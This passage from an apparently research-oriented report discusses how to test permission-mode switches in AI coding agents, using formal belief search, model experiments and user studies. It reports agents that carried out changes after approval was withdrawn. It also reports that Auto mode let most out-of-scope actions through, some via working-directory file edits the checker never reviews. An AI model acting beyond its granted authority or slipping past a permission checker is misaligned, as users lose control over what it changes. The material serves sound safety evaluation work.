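| The pilot adjusts the climb | Climbing | No | No | Yes |

Simulator flights test real pilots on only a few of the possible sequences, while the search covers every sequence but uses a very simple model of a pilot. Rushby argues from experience with hardware and communication protocols that a complete search of a simplified system usually finds more problems than partial testing of the real one.

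Nobody can read a pilot's beliefs directly, so the result depends on the beliefs the analyst writes down. Rushby argues that a plausible belief is enough, because the aim is to find error-prone designs. He says he doesn't know whether his rules match the real autopilot, so the example demonstrates the method but proves nothing about the aircraft. According to *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), other researchers have proposed building the beliefs from questionnaires and refining them step by step, but getting an accurate set from a real operator is still hard.

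Asaf Degani, whose cruise control surprised him on the exit ramp, and Michael Heymann published a similar method, also in 2002. They too run the machine and the user's model of it side by side, but they add the display. They check whether the display and the manual give the user enough information to predict the machine's next mode.

### A search by hand: Shift+Tab in Plan mode

The same method works on Shift+Tab in Claude Code, which can either leave Plan mode or approve a plan. Suppose a user believes that Shift+Tab always leaves Plan mode and never approves anything. The three relevant events are the approval prompt opening when the agent finishes its plan, the user pressing Shift+Tab, and the user pressing Escape. The method checks whether the user believes the plan is approved exactly when the harness has recorded an approval.

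| Events, in order | Harness | User's belief | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift+Tab | Has left Plan mode, nothing approved | The same | Holds |
| Prompt opens | Waits for an answer | The agent is still planning | Holds, since neither has an approval |
| Prompt opens, Escape, Shift+Tab | Has left Plan mode, nothing approved | The same | Holds |
| Prompt opens, Shift+Tab | Has approved the plan, and the agent starts editing | Has left Plan mode, nothing approved | Fails |

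The failure takes only two events. In the second row, the user is already wrong about the prompt, but the mistake does no harm until the next keypress.

Changing the user's beliefs shows which remedies would work. A second user who knows exactly what the key does but hasn't noticed the prompt ends up in the same failing state. Better documentation would help the first user but not the second. A separate key for approval, as in Grok Build, removes the failure for both.

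A third remedy is to ignore Shift+Tab for the first second after the prompt opens. This would protect a user who was already reaching for the key. The search would still find the failure, because these state machines have no clock. In this case the failure is real, since a user can overlook a prompt for much longer than a second.

### The closest experiment on models

Scripted replies don't show how a real model behaves after a switch. Santos-Grueiro tested a similar situation by withdrawing an approval during a task. In 18 tasks, agents running on five models had to read, prepare and then write a change to a local service. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. When the first preparation or write returned, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

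In some runs the agent got no signal. In others it received a factual notice or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the agent completed the change without authority when the service itself didn't check.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
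| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of its requests.

The first column is partly unfair to the models, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have found out with its ordinary reading tools, but Gemma still made the unauthorised change in 13 and Sonnet in nine.

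A notice almost eliminated the problem for the three strongest models. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, it had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. Rewording the notice would not have prevented those failures, but a check at the moment of writing would have. When Santos-Grueiro added such a check, no unauthorised change went through, and the service refused no writes in runs where nothing had changed.

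The status tool worked well only for GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Qwen never used it after the change. This is a good reason for a harness to send mode notices itself rather than rely on the model to look up the mode.

The experiment tested changes to approvals rather than permission modes. Every change reduced the agent's authority and came at the same point in the task, so the results don't show how an agent behaves after a switch that gives it more authority, or after a switch halfway through a long series of edits.

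### An experiment with real switches

An experiment on permission modes could go like this:

1. The researcher picks a step at random before the run, such as the ninth tool call.
2. The agent works on the task in a disposable container until it reaches that step.
3. The researcher makes three copies of the container and the conversation. The first gets a mode switch with a notice. The second continues undisturbed. The third gets a notice that merely repeats the current mode.
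4. All three copies run to the end, and the researcher records every call the agent requests.

Because the copies share everything up to the chosen step, later differences between them come from the switch, the notice or chance. Repeating the test many times averages out chance. The third copy shows whether the interruption alone disturbs the agent. Choosing the step at random avoids the confounding that affects field logs.

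In the first round, the harness should record forbidden calls and let them run inside the container. If it blocked them, the model would learn from the refusal which mode is on, and the researcher could observe only one mistake per run. A second round with blocking on would show how the agent recovers from a refusal.

The researcher can then vary what the model receives:

| Signal | Example | Right behaviour |
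|---|---|---|
| Clear tightening | A notice of Plan mode while the agent is editing | No more edits |
| Clear loosening | An approved plan and a notice of Auto mode | Starts work without asking again |
| No notice | The enforced mode changes silently | None; this measures how much the notice matters |
| Conflict | The user rejects Agent mode, then a notice announces it | Keeps planning and asks |
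| Ambiguity | "Looks good", about one paragraph of the plan | Keeps planning |
| Irrelevant change | A notice that the session has a new name | Carries on as before |

The last row borrows from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), whose tests include changes that should leave the agent's authority alone.

The researcher has to count needless refusals and needless questions as well as unauthorised actions, because an agent that stops work after every switch never does anything unauthorised. *DelegationBench* (2026), which tests when agents should ask for permission, measures both asking too little and asking too much. It also changes one feature of a scenario at a time.

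Ordinary task scores can miss the problem. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval for a database change during each of three tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Four of the five models still made the change in all three tasks, and they received full marks because the official scorer checks only the final database.

### How many runs are enough

If an agent misbehaves in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that 300 runs contain no failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. So after 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which would mean ten bad switches a day for a company whose users make a thousand switches a day. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

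| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 36 | 8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Sonnet's perfect score with a notice. That score is a strong result compared with the 30 failures without a notice, but it can't show that failures are rare enough for daily use.

Runs of the same task aren't fully independent. Three hundred runs of one task measure the agent's behaviour on that task very well, but may predict its behaviour on other tasks poorly. It's usually better to spread the same number of runs over many tasks, with a few runs of each.

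### AmPermBench and the missing benchmark

A researcher could take the tasks from an existing benchmark. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench, which supplied the tasks for the scope study described earlier, to test Claude Code's Auto mode on requests whose goal is clear but whose limits aren't. Each of its four kinds of job comes in 32 versions, which differ in three ways:

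- **How direct the request is**, in four steps from "cancel the stale job" with the job's full name to a remark that the job "could use attention".
- **How many targets it could cover**, in four steps from one named item to a whole range of tickets.
- **How much is at stake**, in two steps, such as a development queue or a production queue.

This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 128 prompts. Each has a fixed reference answer that lists the permitted targets. The agent works in a container with mock command-line tools that log every change.

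Ji and colleagues ran the prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and judged 253 actions. 142 of them went beyond the permitted targets, and Auto mode let 115 of those (81 percent) through. In 51 of the 115, the agent had edited a file in the working directory, and the checker never reviews such edits. Some of those files held the list of stored objects, so deleting a line had the same effect as a delete command. The 81 percent doesn't apply to everyday work, because the benchmark deliberately puts forbidden targets next to permitted ones.

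AmPermBench keeps each run in one mode from start to finish, either Auto or, for comparison, Bypass. The agent completed the task safely in 33 percent of cases in Auto and 30 percent in Bypass. The scope study also used only automatic approval.

Adding a switch would mainly require making the reference answer depend on when an action happens. Each prompt currently has a single reference answer, but after a switch to Plan mode the agent is not allowed to change anything until the user approves a plan.

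Cost is a smaller obstacle. The runs in Auto mode cost about $16 and took about six hours. At that rate, 300 runs for each of the 30 pairs of modes would cost roughly $1,100, though they would take 18 days unless many ran at once.

No published benchmark appears to switch an agent's permission mode partway through a task, but two recent works propose something similar. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sketches a scenario in which the user revokes a task after 45 minutes and the agent tries to query a database five minutes later. In one variant, the agent uses a login it has saved. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls for test environments that change the agent's permissions while it works, which it lists as an open problem.

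### Asking users which mode is on

For users, the researcher can pause a session at an unannounced moment, hide the screen and ask two questions:

- Which mode is on?
- If the agent now tried to delete a file in the project, would the deletion run, would you get a prompt, would a checker decide, or would the harness refuse?

The second question matters more, because people can know a mode's name without knowing what it does, as happened on China Airlines Flight 140. A user of Claude Code might correctly answer "Accept Edits" but wrongly expect a prompt before `rm`. The researcher scores the answer against what the harness would do, given its mode and any saved rules. With four choices, random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

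In the 1980s, Mica Endsley developed this technique of freezing a simulation and questioning the operator to measure how well pilots followed what was going on. People will probably watch the mode once they have been asked about it, so each person's first answer is the most informative, and the study needs many people.

To isolate the effect of a switch, half of the sessions should include one shortly before the pause, and the other half should stay in the same mode throughout. If 40 of 50 people in one group answer correctly, the true share could be between about 67 and 89 percent, so groups of that size would reveal only large differences. It would also be worth comparing people who pressed the key themselves with people whose mode changed through an approved plan or an administrator's policy.

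*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* offers a model for testing what people do at a switch, which asking them doesn't show. Its simulated day had 18 actions, divided into morning, afternoon and evening, and took about 15 minutes. To test a switch, the researcher could change the mode from approval to autonomous between morning and afternoon, then see whether people stop the first unwanted action of the afternoon or wait for a prompt that no longer comes. Like Anthropic's testers, the participants would have no files of their own at risk, so they might be less careful than at work.

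The analyst can also use wrong answers in the formal search. For example, if many people believe that Shift+Tab never approves a plan, the analyst can add that belief to the search and look for other places where it causes problems.

### Which test finds which failure

The three tests overlap less than one might expect, as five failures described earlier show.

| Failure | Harness test | Model test | User test |
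|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor enters Agent mode after the user refuses | Finds it | Shows whether the model questions the conflicting messages | Shows whether people notice |
| The agent treats "let's use it" as an order to carry out the plan | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Shift+Tab approves a plan that the user hasn't read | The formal search shows that it can happen | Misses it | Shows how often it happens |
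| After a switch to Manual, an old rule lets shell commands run unasked | Passes, because the design intends it | Misses it | Finds it, because people predict a prompt |
| Compaction removes "don't action until I tell you to" | Finds it | Shows whether the model obeys the instruction when it is still there | Misses it |

For the last row, Joshi's test uses a scripted summariser that deliberately loses information. After the summariser has run three times in a row, the user's typed messages must still reach the model word for word.

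Harness tests are quick enough to run on every release. The model experiment needs repeating whenever the model changes, even if the harness stays the same, because a new model may respond differently to the same notice. User tests are the slowest and are best run before a company renames a mode, moves a key or changes the default.
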